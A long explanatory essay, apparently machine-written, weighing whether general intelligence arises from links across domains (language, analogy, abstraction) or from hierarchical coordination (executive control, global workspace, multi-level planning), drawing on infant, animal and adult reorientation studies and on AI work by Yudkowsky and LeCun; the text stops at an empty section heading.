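# Does general intelligence come from links across domains or from hierarchical integration?

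## What the question means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many different kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Adult humans have a good deal of it. The same person can learn to drive, keep accounts, comfort a friend and assemble a wardrobe from poor instructions, and most people can manage their first week in a strange city without training. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where this breadth comes from.

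General intelligence is puzzling because learning is so often narrow. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Logan and Klapp had people do sums with letters (does A + 2 = D?). At first the participants counted forward through the alphabet, and each extra step added 486 milliseconds. By the twelfth session of nearly 500 problems, all on the same ten letters, each step added 45 milliseconds. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters and changed nothing else, the time per step rose most of the way back to 486 milliseconds.

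Other practice carries over completely. In a study from the same review, people who spoke both English and German repeated a sentence twelve times in one language, getting faster until they levelled off at about two seconds. They then said the same sentence in the other language just as fast on the first try. People can handle new things, which they couldn't do if all learning were like the letter sums. So either something turns narrow skills into broad ability, or the skills were less narrow than they looked.

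### The two accounts

A domain is a class of problems that share subject matter and methods, such as navigation, arithmetic or chess. A specialised capacity is a skill or mechanism that works well in one domain or does one internal job, such as holding a phone number in mind for a few seconds. Nobody has a firm rule for where one domain ends and another begins, so it is unclear, for example, whether reading a street map and finding a way through a wood belong to the same domain. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Fodor (1983) assumes that people can tell domains apart before settling how the mind is built. He points out that without this assumption, the question of whether a mechanism crosses domains doesn't arise.

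On the horizontal account, general intelligence comes from links that let one domain's knowledge or methods serve another. On the vertical account, it comes from higher-level processes that select, combine and direct specialised capacities. The accounts differ on what a builder who already has many good specialist systems should add. Both could be partly true of the same mind, in which case the dispute is over which contributes more. Two other views fit neither account. On one, enough specialists amount to general intelligence without either addition. On the other, a single broadly applicable way of learning produces both the skills and the breadth.

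### A worked example

Suppose a system has four specialised capacities: language, navigation, number and social inference (working out what other people want, believe or feel). It can find its own way around town, but nobody has taught it to give directions. A lost dinner guest then phones to ask how to reach the house.

A direct link between navigation and language is enough for giving directions. Navigation already represents the route as an ordered series of landmarks and turns, and language can already be used to recount events in order, as in a story. The link only has to put landmarks where the events would go to produce "pass the church, cross the bridge, then left." Number and social inference are not involved, and no higher-level process combines navigation and language.

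Suppose the system has a coordinator instead of the link. The coordinator holds the goal, which is for the guest to arrive. It calls on navigation for a route, passes the result to language and waits. It doesn't have to contain any street maps or grammar, but it does need a rough idea of what each capacity is good for, a way to pass results between them, and a test of whether the job is done. If the guest answers "yes, yes, got it" in a doubtful voice and dinner is in twenty minutes, the coordinator can call on social inference, which detects the doubt, and on number, which calculates that the walk takes twenty-five minutes, and then go back to navigation for a shorter route. A lone link between navigation and language can do none of that. A horizontal system would need more links, and each would have to exist before the call or form during it.

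Each of n capacities can pair with n − 1 others, so linking every pair directly takes n(n − 1)/2 links. Linking each capacity to a coordinator instead takes n links. The difference hardly matters with four capacities, which need six direct links or four links to a coordinator. With 50 capacities, the numbers are 1,225 and 50, and adding one more capacity requires 50 new direct links or one new link to the coordinator.

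This arithmetic overstates the advantage of the vertical account. Many pairs, such as juggling and tax law, probably need no link at all. Capacities can also pass results along a chain, so 49 links are enough to join 50 capacities into one network, though a slow and indirect one. Or all 50 could read and write a common format, which takes about 50 translations and no coordinator. The coordinator's 50 links also leave out the hard part, which is choosing which capacities to use. Fifty capacities have 2<sup>50</sup> possible subsets, about a million billion, even ignoring the order in which they are called. The count does show that linking every pair separately is a bad way to build a broad mind, so the horizontal account needs links that each serve many pairs.

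### Other uses of the two words

"Horizontal" and "vertical" have no settled meanings in this field, and they are nearly swapped from one literature to another.

Fodor applied the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" to mental faculties. He defined a horizontal faculty as "a functionally distinguishable cognitive system whose operations cross content domains." Judgment is the traditional example, since on this view we use the same faculty to tell weight from mass, torts from misdemeanours, and one aesthetic idea from another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this picture back to Plato and Aristotle. A vertical faculty is specific to one subject matter. Fodor coined that term for his reading of Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology, who denied that general faculties of memory, attention or judgment exist. For Gall, a musician's memory for music and judgment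 of melody are aspects of a single aptitude for music, and the aptitude for mathematics is a separate mechanism with its own memory.

Many of the specialised capacities that both accounts start from are therefore vertical faculties in Fodor's sense. A coordinator that can call on any of them, whatever the topic, would be a horizontal faculty, even though it is central to the vertical account. Fodor's theory includes both kinds of faculty. He updated Gall's faculties into "modules", which handle perception and deliver their results to central systems that reason and decide. This fits the vertical account only loosely, because the central systems have little control over the modules. *Modularity of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists mandatory operation among a module's nine features, meaning that a module responds to its input automatically and the central systems can't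 decide when it works.

In education research, the words describe how one piece of learning helps another. The psychologist Robert M. Gagné distinguished vertical from lateral transfer in the early 1960s, according to *Le transfert des apprentissages et la réforme de l'éducation au Québec* (Péladeau, Forget and Gagné, 2005; the co-author is a different Gagné). In vertical transfer, simpler skills help someone learn a complex skill that needs them. *A Comparison of Cognitive and Behavioral Programs* (Freeze, 1984) gives the example of long division, which pupils learn more easily once they can subtract and multiply. Gagné also made the stronger claim that nobody can master a complex skill without first mastering its elements. Péladeau and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children never grasped "smaller" or "larger" before "equal", whatever the order of the lessons. In lateral transfer,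 which the National Academies call horizontal transfer, someone applies what they have learned to new uses at what Gagné called "roughly the same level of complexity". For example, a child might use fractions learned at school to divide up a jointly owned marble collection.

Lateral transfer is close to what the horizontal account needs, though fractions and marbles are not very far apart. Vertical transfer matches the vertical account less well. Long division includes subtraction but does not supervise it, and a pupil with many arithmetic skills built on simpler ones may still lack a way to decide when to use arithmetic. Vertical transfer can even link domains, because a simple skill can be part of complex skills in two different subjects, an observation Péladeau and colleagues credit to the psychologists Singley and Anderson.

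A third usage comes from AI discussions. In *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizontal generality is the ability to contribute to many different tasks, and vertical generality is the ability to complete a task efficiently with little outside help. Calculators and search engines have horizontal generality, animals and plants have vertical generality, and humans arguably lead on both. A reply to the post measures horizontal generality by counting the tasks a system can contribute to. The reply lists three tasks: inventing and deploying a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and being a cat that catches mice and raises kittens. A calculator can contribute to two of them and a cat to one. Vertical generality is measured as the share of a task's mental subtasks that the system can do for itself, and by this measure the cat does very well on its one task.

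These measures cover how much a system can do, but not why it can do it. A calculator, for example, contributes to many tasks even though it has no links between domains and nothing to coordinate. Further down the same page, another commenter uses "horizontal generality" to mean carrying a solution from one problem to another with the same structure, such as treating a delivery route as a problem in graph theory. This is almost exactly the horizontal account, although the term had a different meaning earlier on the page.

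### Three questions that get confused

Writers on general intelligence are often answering different questions:

- Why do people differ in ability? Intelligence testing grew up around this one, along with its best-known finding, that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively.
- What makes humans more general than other animals? Chimpanzees are close relatives with much the same body plan, and none of them has learned chemistry.
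- What would make a machine general?

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Marathon runners need legs to finish, but because they all have legs, having them doesn't explain the differences in their finishing times. Similarly, a coordinator or a set of links that all healthy human brains share could be the whole reason humans are so general without explaining any of the differences in their test scores.

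Gall inferred separate faculties from differences between people. If Jones is good at mathematics and bad at metaphysics, and Smith is the reverse, he reasoned, then two distinct mechanisms must be at work. Fodor replies that the same general-purpose faculties could produce both profiles, as long as mathematics and metaphysics draw on different mixes of them. Perhaps music takes a lot of perceptual acuity, a little sensibility and very long fingers. Jones could then be better at music than Smith because his mix is closer to the ideal one, without there being a faculty of music. Fodor also quotes the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1927 that earlier faculty theorists had seldom been concerned with individual differences. They wanted to describe what all people have in common.

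Answers about people may not carry over to machines. Evolution made the human brain by modifying an ape's, under tight limits on energy and on how much a person can learn in one lifetime. Engineers, who face different limits, can copy a trained system, add new parts to it, or train it on more text than anyone could read. A machine might therefore become general by a route that no animal took, and it might be general while still doing many things worse than a person. Human evidence is still useful because humans are the example of general intelligence that researchers have studied longest.

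### How developers train a language model

Much of the evidence about machines comes from language models, and it makes little sense without the two main stages of their training.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, in the direction that lowers the error. The text covers subjects as varied as cookery, case law, chess and computer code, and a single model has to predict text on all of them, with the same objective throughout.

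Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model makes whole attempts at a task, such as a proof or a working program, and an automatic checker, a human or another model scores them. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored better. Developers can confine this stage to one domain, such as mathematics, and test whether the model has improved in another. This is a very direct test of the horizontal account, but its weakness is that pretraining has already covered nearly every subject, so reinforcement learning may be bringing out links that already existed.

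People often use a model inside a harness, which is software that gives it memory, tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Some harnesses also select which tool or other model to call next. Such a harness does much the same job as the coordinator in the dinner-guest example, and researchers can remove it to measure what the model does alone.

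## The case for connections across domains

Many animals are very good at one thing but can't use that ability for anything else. A honeybee steers by the sun and corrects for the sun's movement, but as far as anyone knows it does this only to travel and to tell other bees where to fly. In 1976 the psychologist Paul Rozin proposed that intelligence grows when mechanisms like this become available for new purposes. At first, a mechanism serves only the behaviour it evolved for. Later, over many generations or within one childhood, other parts of the mind gain access to it. Rozin called this accessibility, and he returned to it in *Adaptive Evolution Applied to Cognition and the Concept of Accessibility* (1984).

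Learning to read is a good example. A child who can hear the difference between "bat" and "pat" must already separate the first sound from the rest when listening. But many four-year-olds can't do this on purpose, and they get stuck if someone asks them to say "bat" without the "b". The letters of an alphabet represent those sounds. Rozin argued that a child has to gain deliberate access to distinctions their hearing already makes in order to read them.

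The archaeologist Steven Mithen used a similar idea to explain the prehistory of the human mind. Mithen (1996) argues that people in the long early part of the Stone Age thought about each domain separately, so their social life had little to do with their tools or the natural world. He dates a dramatic rise in "cognitive fluidity", the mixing of these domains, to about 50,000 years ago. His book of the same year, *The Prehistory of the Mind*, compares the mind to a cathedral. According to Prospect's *Excavating the mind*, the nave is general intelligence and the chapels are specialised intelligences, at first walled off from the nave and from one another. Social and natural-history intelligence joined up about 100,000 years ago, and technical intelligence followed 40,000 to 70,000 years ago.

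Mithen's account of art, described in Times Higher Education's *Ancestral thoughts*, shows what mixing the domains is supposed to achieve. To carve an animal that means something to other people, the carver needs social intelligence to communicate on purpose, technical intelligence to shape an object to a plan, and natural-history intelligence, which people already use to read a hoof-print as a sign of an absent animal. Someone could have all three and still never make art if they couldn't use them together.

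Old tools and carvings are weak evidence for links across domains, because other changes could have produced them. *The Prehistory of the Mind*, a later work with the same title as Mithen's book, lists better working memory and executive control among the leading explanations for the apparent jump in culture. Making tools with several parts that must fit together takes planning and sustained attention, which seems closer to hierarchical integration. Mithen's metaphor is also ambiguous. He writes that the last redesign came when doors and windows were put in the chapel walls, "or perhaps when a new 'superchapel' was constructed". The doors represent links between domains, but the superchapel could easily represent a system that coordinates them.

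In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, Fodor granted that a mind can't consist only of specialised modules, since people can balance their chequebooks and can't have an innate intelligence for that. Something must combine the knowledge in different modules, and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has a specific proposal about what it is.

### Language as the connector

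Spelke holds that human infants have several separate systems of "core knowledge", some of which other animals share. *Précis of What Babies Know* covers systems for objects, places, number and people, among others. Hauser and Spelke (2004) argue in *Evolutionary and developmental foundations of human knowledge* that studying infants and animals can help explain how adults compute square roots, cook soufflés and find their way around the Tokyo subway. Infants and animals do none of these things, so adults must have some way of doing more with these systems.

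Spelke proposes that language connects the domains. Its vocabulary includes words for things in every domain, and its grammar can combine those words across domains. A child can learn "left" from a system that represents the shape of a room and "blue" from one that represents colour, then combine them in "left of the blue wall". Language would thus be a common format that many capacities can use, so they wouldn't need a separate link between every pair.

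The main test of this idea began in 1986, when the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. If the food is where a long wall meets a short wall on its right, the diagonally opposite corner fits that description too. Smells and markings distinguished the two corners, but the rats went to the correct one only half the time, according to Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe (2013), in *Two Fields Are Better Than One*. A rat that had eaten in a corner smelling of peppermint was as likely to go to the opposite corner, which smelled of liquorice, as to return to the peppermint one.

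Toddlers did much the same in a small rectangular room with one coloured wall. They made about 80% of their searches at the two corners that fitted the room's shape, without favouring the correct one. Adults chose the correct corner 96% of the time.

In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) tried to stop adults from using language for a few minutes. Sixteen students took turns in a white felt room, 1.92 by 1.23 metres, where one of the two shorter walls was blue. Each student watched an experimenter hide a ring of keys in a corner, turned round at least ten times with closed eyes, then opened their eyes and pointed to where they thought the keys were. During the first four trials, the student also had to continuously repeat a recording of newspaper articles aloud, word by word. Each student then did four trials without talking, followed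 by four more in a room with no blue wall.

Without the talking task, the students used the blue wall and usually picked the correct corner. While repeating speech, they still used the shape of the room but chose the correct corner no more often than the opposite one. They did no better than they later did in the all-white room, where nothing distinguished the two corners.

Repeating speech is hard, and perhaps any hard task would have had this effect. To test this, the researchers had 16 people repeat speech in a slightly larger room and another 16 clap along to a rhythm that changed every eight beats. In a separate test, clapping interfered with people's search for an L among Ts on a screen at least as much as repeating speech did. Clapping also made people worse at finding the hidden object, but they still favoured the correct corner, and repeating speech impaired their search for the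 object significantly more.

Twelve of the 16 people repeating speech reported noticing the blue wall by their first search, and several said they had tried to use it and couldn't. To further test whether people repeating speech took in the blue wall, the researchers hid a sticker directly behind either that wall or the white wall opposite, then carried both walls out of the room. Eleven of 12 people still pointed to the correct wall while repeating speech. When the object was instead in a corner to the left or right of a wall, they remembered the side but chose the blue and white walls equally often.

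Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues estimated that repeating speech reduced the use of room shape alone by 2% and the use of colour alone by at most 8%. If it had no special effect on combining shape and colour, it should have reduced correct choices by about 10%, but the actual drop was much larger. This result is almost ideal for the horizontal account, because both capacities still worked and only the connection between them seemed to fail.

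### What happened in later experiments

Other researchers couldn't reproduce the full effect. In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) repeated the first experiment with 19 students. Repeating speech made the students worse at using the blue wall, but they still used it more often than chance would predict.

Ratliff and Newcombe suspected that the original instructions were part of the problem. Participants had heard only that they would "see something happening" and should try to notice it. Another 19 students were told in advance that they would have to find a hidden object, and they had one practice trial. For them, repeating speech made no significant difference. A practice trial could easily have helped people decide what to pay attention to, but it is hard to see how it could have given them a substitute for the medium in which they combine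 information.

Ratliff and Newcombe also gave 16 students a spatial task, which was to picture a block letter and go round its corners, saying "yes" or "no" to whether each was, for instance, at the top or bottom. The task needs very little language, but it reduced their performance to the level seen in the all-white room. It seemed to interfere more than repeating speech had, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

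Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009), in *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, tested the language explanation more directly. They had 24 adults search while repeating either ordinary prose or nonsense syllables. On Spelke's account, words and grammar do the combining, so prose should have interfered more than nonsense. The adults did far better than chance with both, and if anything slightly worse with the nonsense. In a later set of experiments, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating prose disrupted searches only when the instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual information.

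People with little language can also do the task. Twyman and colleagues describe a study in which people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, performed no differently from other adults. They had spoken for years before losing language, so it might already have changed how they navigated. That wouldn't explain the performance of a group of deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a structured sign language. They picked the correct corner 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A younger group who grew up with one did better, but the older group also did worse on a spatial task without disorientation, so their difficulty may not have been specific to combining cues. Ratliff and Newcombe cite an experiment in which even toddlers of 18 months could use a coloured wall when the room was made four times as large.

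Chickens, pigeons, monkeys, fish, mice and ants can all use features such as a coloured wall to find the right place after being disoriented, even though they have no language to express a phrase like "left of the blue wall". Twyman and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The animals usually have a lot of training, whereas adult humans solve the problem almost at once. In many of the studies, the correct corner also stayed the same from trial to trial, and under those conditions even rats in a box like Cheng's eventually learn to use the other cues.

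Spelke and her colleagues have another explanation for the successes of animals and toddlers. The searcher might first use the room's shape to narrow the choice to two corners, then head for the coloured one, without representing "left of the blue wall". As evidence, they put children in a circular room with a red cylinder and two identical blue boxes. The children nearly always found a toy hidden in the cylinder, but when it was in a box they guessed between the two, although they could have used the cylinder's position to tell the boxes apart. Twyman and colleagues reply that the containers were close together and movable, which makes them poor guides to direction.

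Even if Spelke's group is right about the two steps, shape and colour together determine where the animal goes, without any language. Language may still help cues work together faster and more flexibly. For example, children who normally fail the task can succeed after hearing that "red can help you". This hint only draws attention to the useful cue, without giving the object's position relative to the red wall, so its role is closer to a coordinator's than to a shared format's. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024), in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge*, also question whether language combines the knowledge. The horizontal account doesn't depend on the answer, since other things could provide the links.

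### How analogy works

Analogy is a more powerful kind of link, because it can carry a whole method from one domain to another. Suppose someone understands how a lamp gets dimmer with distance and wants to know how much fainter a siren will be at 200 metres than at 100. They could get there in three steps:

1. **Retrieve a source case.** They have to think of the lamp. This is harder than it sounds, because a siren is more likely to remind them of other loud noises, and laboratory studies find that people often miss a useful analogy until someone points it out.
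2. **Map the relations.** The siren corresponds to the lamp, sound to light, and the sound's intensity to the light's brightness. The lamp's colour and glass correspond to nothing and drop out. What carries over is that a fixed power P spreads over a sphere of area 4πr², so the intensity at distance r is P/4πr². Doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter.
3. **Adapt the solution.** Sirens differ from lamps in ways that matter. The ground reflects some of the sound and the air absorbs some. A quarter of the intensity is also a drop of only 6 decibels, which most people would hear as well over half as loud.

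Each of these steps can fail on its own. A person might think of the lamp but match up the wrong parts, or map everything correctly and then wrongly conclude that the siren will sound a quarter as loud. So someone who knows a great deal about lamps may still be unable to apply that knowledge to sirens.

### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) treat this kind of reuse as central to intelligence. They distinguish capability, the ability to do things, from intelligence, which is doing "more with less". An intelligent system has a modest set of compact ideas and extends them to new problems by analogy, with small changes. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic and contains many efficient methods, but it can't draw analogies between them or modify one to do something new. They write that a gifted mathematician is often a rather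 poor calculator and much better at seeing that different things have the same form.

Krakauer and colleagues' examples include the inverse square law and the brain's spatial maps. The law leaves out nearly everything about a particular case and keeps the relation between strength and distance, which is why physicists can use it for gravity, electrostatics, acoustics and electromagnetism. The maps evolved to represent space but also process information that isn't spatial, which is very much what Rozin meant by accessibility.

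Compact ideas are also easy to pass on. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, that let them infer which set was in use. With spoken instructions, humans could develop the same pattern in minutes. Here people use language to pass on a useful abstraction (a compact description that keeps what several cases have in common), whether or not they also use it to combine shape and colour.

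Krakauer and colleagues' argument succeeds partly because they define intelligence as doing more with less. By that definition, a system that relied on brute force would be unintelligent however many problems it solved. It would still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which is about breadth. They accept that any elegant method has a brute-force alternative that also works. The horizontal account depends more on the claim that brute force fails on unfamiliar tasks, where nobody has stored an answer, while compact ideas keep working. That is plausible, but it needs evidence. In 2025 they considered this kind of intelligence unproven in language models. Experiments on transfer in those models can help test for it.

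### When the link runs through an abstraction

Someone who has worked out both the lamp and the siren can keep the general idea that something spreading evenly from a point in three dimensions gets weaker with the square of the distance. They can apply this idea directly to the next case, without going back to either example. They now connect lamps to sirens through the general idea.

An abstract law solves a problem for the horizontal account, which is that there are too many pairs of fields to compare separately. Fitting a field to the law once connects it to all the others that fit it. A broad mind needs abstractions like this because each one links many pairs of fields.

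The inverse square law also adds a vertical step to the horizontal account, because it is at a higher level than the cases it covers. But it doesn't do a coordinator's job of choosing problems, assigning work or checking results, and it helps only people who realise that it applies.

The noise from a long, busy motorway comes from a line, so it spreads over something like a cylinder, whose area grows in proportion to distance rather than to the square of distance. Doubling the distance therefore halves the intensity, a drop of 3 decibels instead of 6. The siren formula gives the wrong answer here, but someone who remembers why it works can easily fix it by replacing the sphere with a cylinder.

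A supporter of the horizontal account can say that a good abstraction includes its own conditions of use, because knowing when an idea applies is part of understanding it. A supporter of the vertical account can say that somebody still has to consider several ideas, choose one and notice if it isn't working. Both descriptions fit the motorway case. A case that could distinguish them is a person or machine that has all the relevant abstractions and still fails at a new problem. Fixing the failure with better abstractions would favour the horizontal account, while fixing it with better selection and checking would favour the vertical one.

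### What the horizontal account has to show

The account needs evidence that links cause breadth. Researchers could disrupt a link while leaving the capacities at each end intact, as Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tried to do, and see whether performance on unfamiliar tasks suffers. They could also teach something in one domain and see whether people or machines improve in another. Mutualism, the theory that abilities strengthen one another as they develop, predicts that those who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Theories without such links predict the same pattern, so the pattern isn't enough to show that links cause breadth.

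The improvement also has to extend to tasks very different from the one practised. Combining a wall's colour with a room's shape is useful, but a mind limited to such combinations wouldn't be very general. Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that the two tasks simply share a component, as long division and splitting a bill share subtraction, or that the learner would have learned the second task just as quickly without the first.

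Finally, the links have to account for more of the breadth than coordination does. Suppose people who already know the relevant ideas do badly on new problems, but do well once given a checklist that tells them to compare several approaches and test the result. The links would still be necessary, since the checklist would be useless to someone with no ideas to compare, but a lack of links wouldn't explain why those people had done badly.

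## The case for hierarchical integration

On the vertical account, general intelligence comes mainly from processes that coordinate the rest of the mind. For example, a cook who can roast a chicken, boil potatoes and make gravy may still serve the chicken at seven and the potatoes at half past. Learning more about any one dish wouldn't fix the timing. The cook needs to decide what to start first, watch all three dishes and notice when one is falling behind.

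The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes the mind as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts. Some parts are specialised for tasks in the outside world, but others have internal jobs. He compares these with the heart, which supplies the oxygen a predator needs for running but isn't specialised for chasing prey. Without a heart, the predator couldn't hunt at all. Similarly, a brain system that forms memories could be necessary for almost every task, even though it can't do any task by itself.

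Yudkowsky argued against what he called "physics envy", the hope that all of intelligence would follow from a single principle such as logic or parallel processing. He thought intelligence required the right parts doing the right things, rather than just any set of cooperating parts.

### Five levels and a light bulb

The paper divides the mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky's main example is imagining a triangular light bulb, which he estimates took him less than a second. For a lamp designer, the levels might work like this:

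1. Code does the basic computing, or neurons do in a person. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so an image that appears within a second takes fewer than 200 steps in sequence, with a vast number of neurons working at once.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision, deal with edges, shading and curved surfaces. The visual system has no built-in knowledge of light bulbs. Yudkowsky thinks it can also run in reverse, from a general shape down to the edges, and so produce a mental picture.
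3. Concepts come from experience, and the mind stores them for reuse. The designer's "light bulb" includes the fact that bulbs are glass. Their "triangular" comes from many objects that had a shape in common but not a colour.
4. A thought combines concepts for one occasion. Here "triangular" modifies "light bulb". A triangle is flat and a bulb isn't, so the shape becomes a pyramid. A glass pyramid could cut someone, so its edges become rounded.
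5. Deliberation is a series of thoughts with a purpose. Yudkowsky's example ends with the picture, but a designer might go on to notice that the bulb won't roll off a table, then wonder whether flat glass would crack in the heat.

Each level depends on the one below. To show why, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who want a machine to add 32-bit numbers but don't know that addition works bit by bit. They could try to store the answer for every pair of numbers, but there are 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, or about 18 billion billion. A small circuit that adds the bits can compute any answer without storing them all. He thought AI researchers were making the same mistake with common sense by writing out facts such as "anyone who goes from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C", which a mind that can picture the journey doesn't need to be given.

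In most of this hierarchy, higher levels consist of lower ones but don't control them. Thoughts consist of concepts, much as long division consists of simpler sums. Control occurs near the top, where the mind generates many possible thoughts and keeps those relevant to its current question or goal. The light bulb example also needs a link across domains. The shape comes from geometry and the worry about cuts comes from experience with broken glass, and one can affect the other because both are in the same mental picture.

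### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky presented the light bulb as an illustration, not as evidence, and he later became less attached to the theory. In a 2006 mailing list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, he still considers it a decent hypothesis about human intelligence. But he no longer uses "complexity" as an explanation, because you can't tell what to expect from something just by calling it complex. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says he had thought he was writing about AI when he was really writing about how the human mind evolved. He compares his mistake to that of people who don't understand flight and suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

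Yudkowsky later put more emphasis on what all general intelligences have in common. In 2002 he had denied that intelligence was the complex expression of a simple principle, but in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) he writes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work. Both could be true, since a simple principle can explain why many complicated engines run. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, comes closer to the view that general intelligence comes from links across domains. Its page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* describes "mental gears" that people can reuse in many situations, and compares a driver who has memorised a few routes with one who has studied a map.

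Language models are a partial test of the 2002 paper. Yudkowsky expected designers to start with sensory modalities and thought human language might come much later, as one skill among others. Developers instead got broad ability by training models on text. This counts heavily against the five levels as a recipe for AI, though it is weak evidence about how people imagine things such as light bulbs. Yudkowsky also expected a successful AI project to begin with a mind that was general but feeble and to improve it from there. Early language models fit this prediction better, since they wrote poetry, code and history, all badly.

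### Working memory and executive control

Psychologists have proposed working memory and executive functions as a more specific candidate for the top of the hierarchy. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available while someone uses it. Executive functions control what working memory holds and what the person does next by keeping a goal active, switching attention and suppressing habits that would interfere.

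In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue that domain-general mechanisms let people solve problems that evolution didn't prepare them for. A specialised module can evolve only for a problem that keeps coming up. A new problem has no ready-made response, so domain-general mechanisms have to try combining the results of several modules in new ways.

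Like Rozin, they use reading as an example, but they emphasise the conscious effort of bringing vision and language together, which most children have to keep up for years. They also cite Mithen, who compared specialised intelligences to chapels that needed either doors between them or a superchapel. In their view, executive control lets information out of these specialised intelligences.

The biologist Bernd Heinrich tested ravens with meat hanging from a perch on a long string. A successful bird pulled up some string with its beak, held it under a foot and repeated this until it reached the meat. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new. The birds didn't pull if the string held a rock, or meat that looked too large. Heinrich thinks they tried out the plan in their heads. But each pull also brings the food closer, which might encourage a bird to keep pulling without a plan.

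Two human tasks provide better evidence because they have little in common except the need to keep track of several goals. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern. In the Tower of Hanoi, they move a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Scores on the two correlated at 0.77 in a study that Chiappe and MacDonald cite, so they share about 59% of their variance (0.77<sup>2</sup>). Another study found that general ability predicted performance early in learning a skill but not after enough practice, provided the task stayed the same. That fits a coordinator that mainly handles new problems. But this evidence is about differences between people, which may not explain what makes nearly everyone so capable.

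### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that many specialised processes in the brain compete to put information into a "global workspace". The workspace holds very little at a time, but its contents become available to all the other processes. If someone smells smoke while doing their accounts, the smell displaces the accounts from the workspace. The processes for memory, language and navigation can then use that information to recall the forgotten toast, warn the family and find the way to the kitchen.

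In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues simulated a workspace doing the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour and have to name the ink colour. Specialised processors could read the word on their own, because reading is a habit, but naming the ink colour required the workspace to suppress that habit. The workspace was most active while the model was learning the task, and it became active again after errors.

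The theory is mainly about consciousness. *Systems Explaining Systems* (Semmler, 2026) applies related ideas to intelligence. It proposes that higher systems learn what the activity of lower ones means and send back context. A shadow would then be treated differently depending on whether the higher systems represented the situation as danger, play or home. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

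Unlike the coordinator that helped the dinner guest, a workspace doesn't have to contain a plan. It broadcasts the information about the smoke, but something else, such as executive control, has to determine the response.

### Functions that run through the whole system

A separate coordinator may not be enough. Thórisson and Nivel (2009), in *Holistic Intelligence*, argue that learning, awareness of time, and allocating attention across tasks have to be part of everything a mind does.

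Advocates of hierarchical integration give the example of a household robot that can wash dishes, do laundry, cook and play with the cat. If the cat jumps into the washing machine, a robot with a separate program for each chore might still start the wash, even if it does every chore well. A coordinating program that received only finished reports from the laundry program might also detect the cat too late. The robot needs a way to change its priorities within vision, movement and memory.

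Time is similar, because no single module can deal with everything a deadline affects. If the robot has to get money for the babysitter before the bank closes, the deadline affects how fast it walks, which route it takes and whether it finishes the dishes first.

The paper is two pages long and reports no experiments. But the example of the cat is a good reason to think that higher-level control can be spread through a system instead of located in a single component at the top.

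### Planning at several levels

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a machine that plans at several levels of detail. Someone travelling to a wedding in another city can predict that a certain train will get them there, but they can't plan every footstep in advance, because footsteps depend on who is standing on the platform. In LeCun's design, a high-level model predicts a long way ahead in little detail and plans a few stages, such as reaching the station. Each stage becomes the goal of a lower-level model, which predicts only a few moments ahead but in much more detail.

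Hierarchical planning can greatly reduce the work of finding a plan. Suppose a task takes 12 moves, with four options for each. A planner that tried every sequence would try 4<sup>12</sup>, or about 17 million. A hierarchical planner might first choose three stages from four options each, which gives 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 outlines. Filling in four moves for each stage of the best outline takes another 3 × 4<sup>4</sup> = 768 attempts, for a total of 832. The saving depends on choosing useful stages that the lower level of the planner can reach.

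LeCun's design includes a "configurator" that sets up the other components for the task at hand. He also wanted a single adjustable model of the world, so that the machine could reuse what it knew and perhaps reason by analogy. The design therefore has links across domains as well as a hierarchy. He left open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into stages, which a hierarchical account most needs to explain.

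LeCun and colleagues at Meta have since built some of the lower level. Their 2025 model, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories by predicting the effects of possible movements. To have the arm pick up an object and move it, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so people did the high-level planning. Agents based on language models often write their own list of stages in words, but the same model may then carry them out. In that case the hierarchy is in how people use the model and needn't match any division inside it.

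### Economy and interdependence

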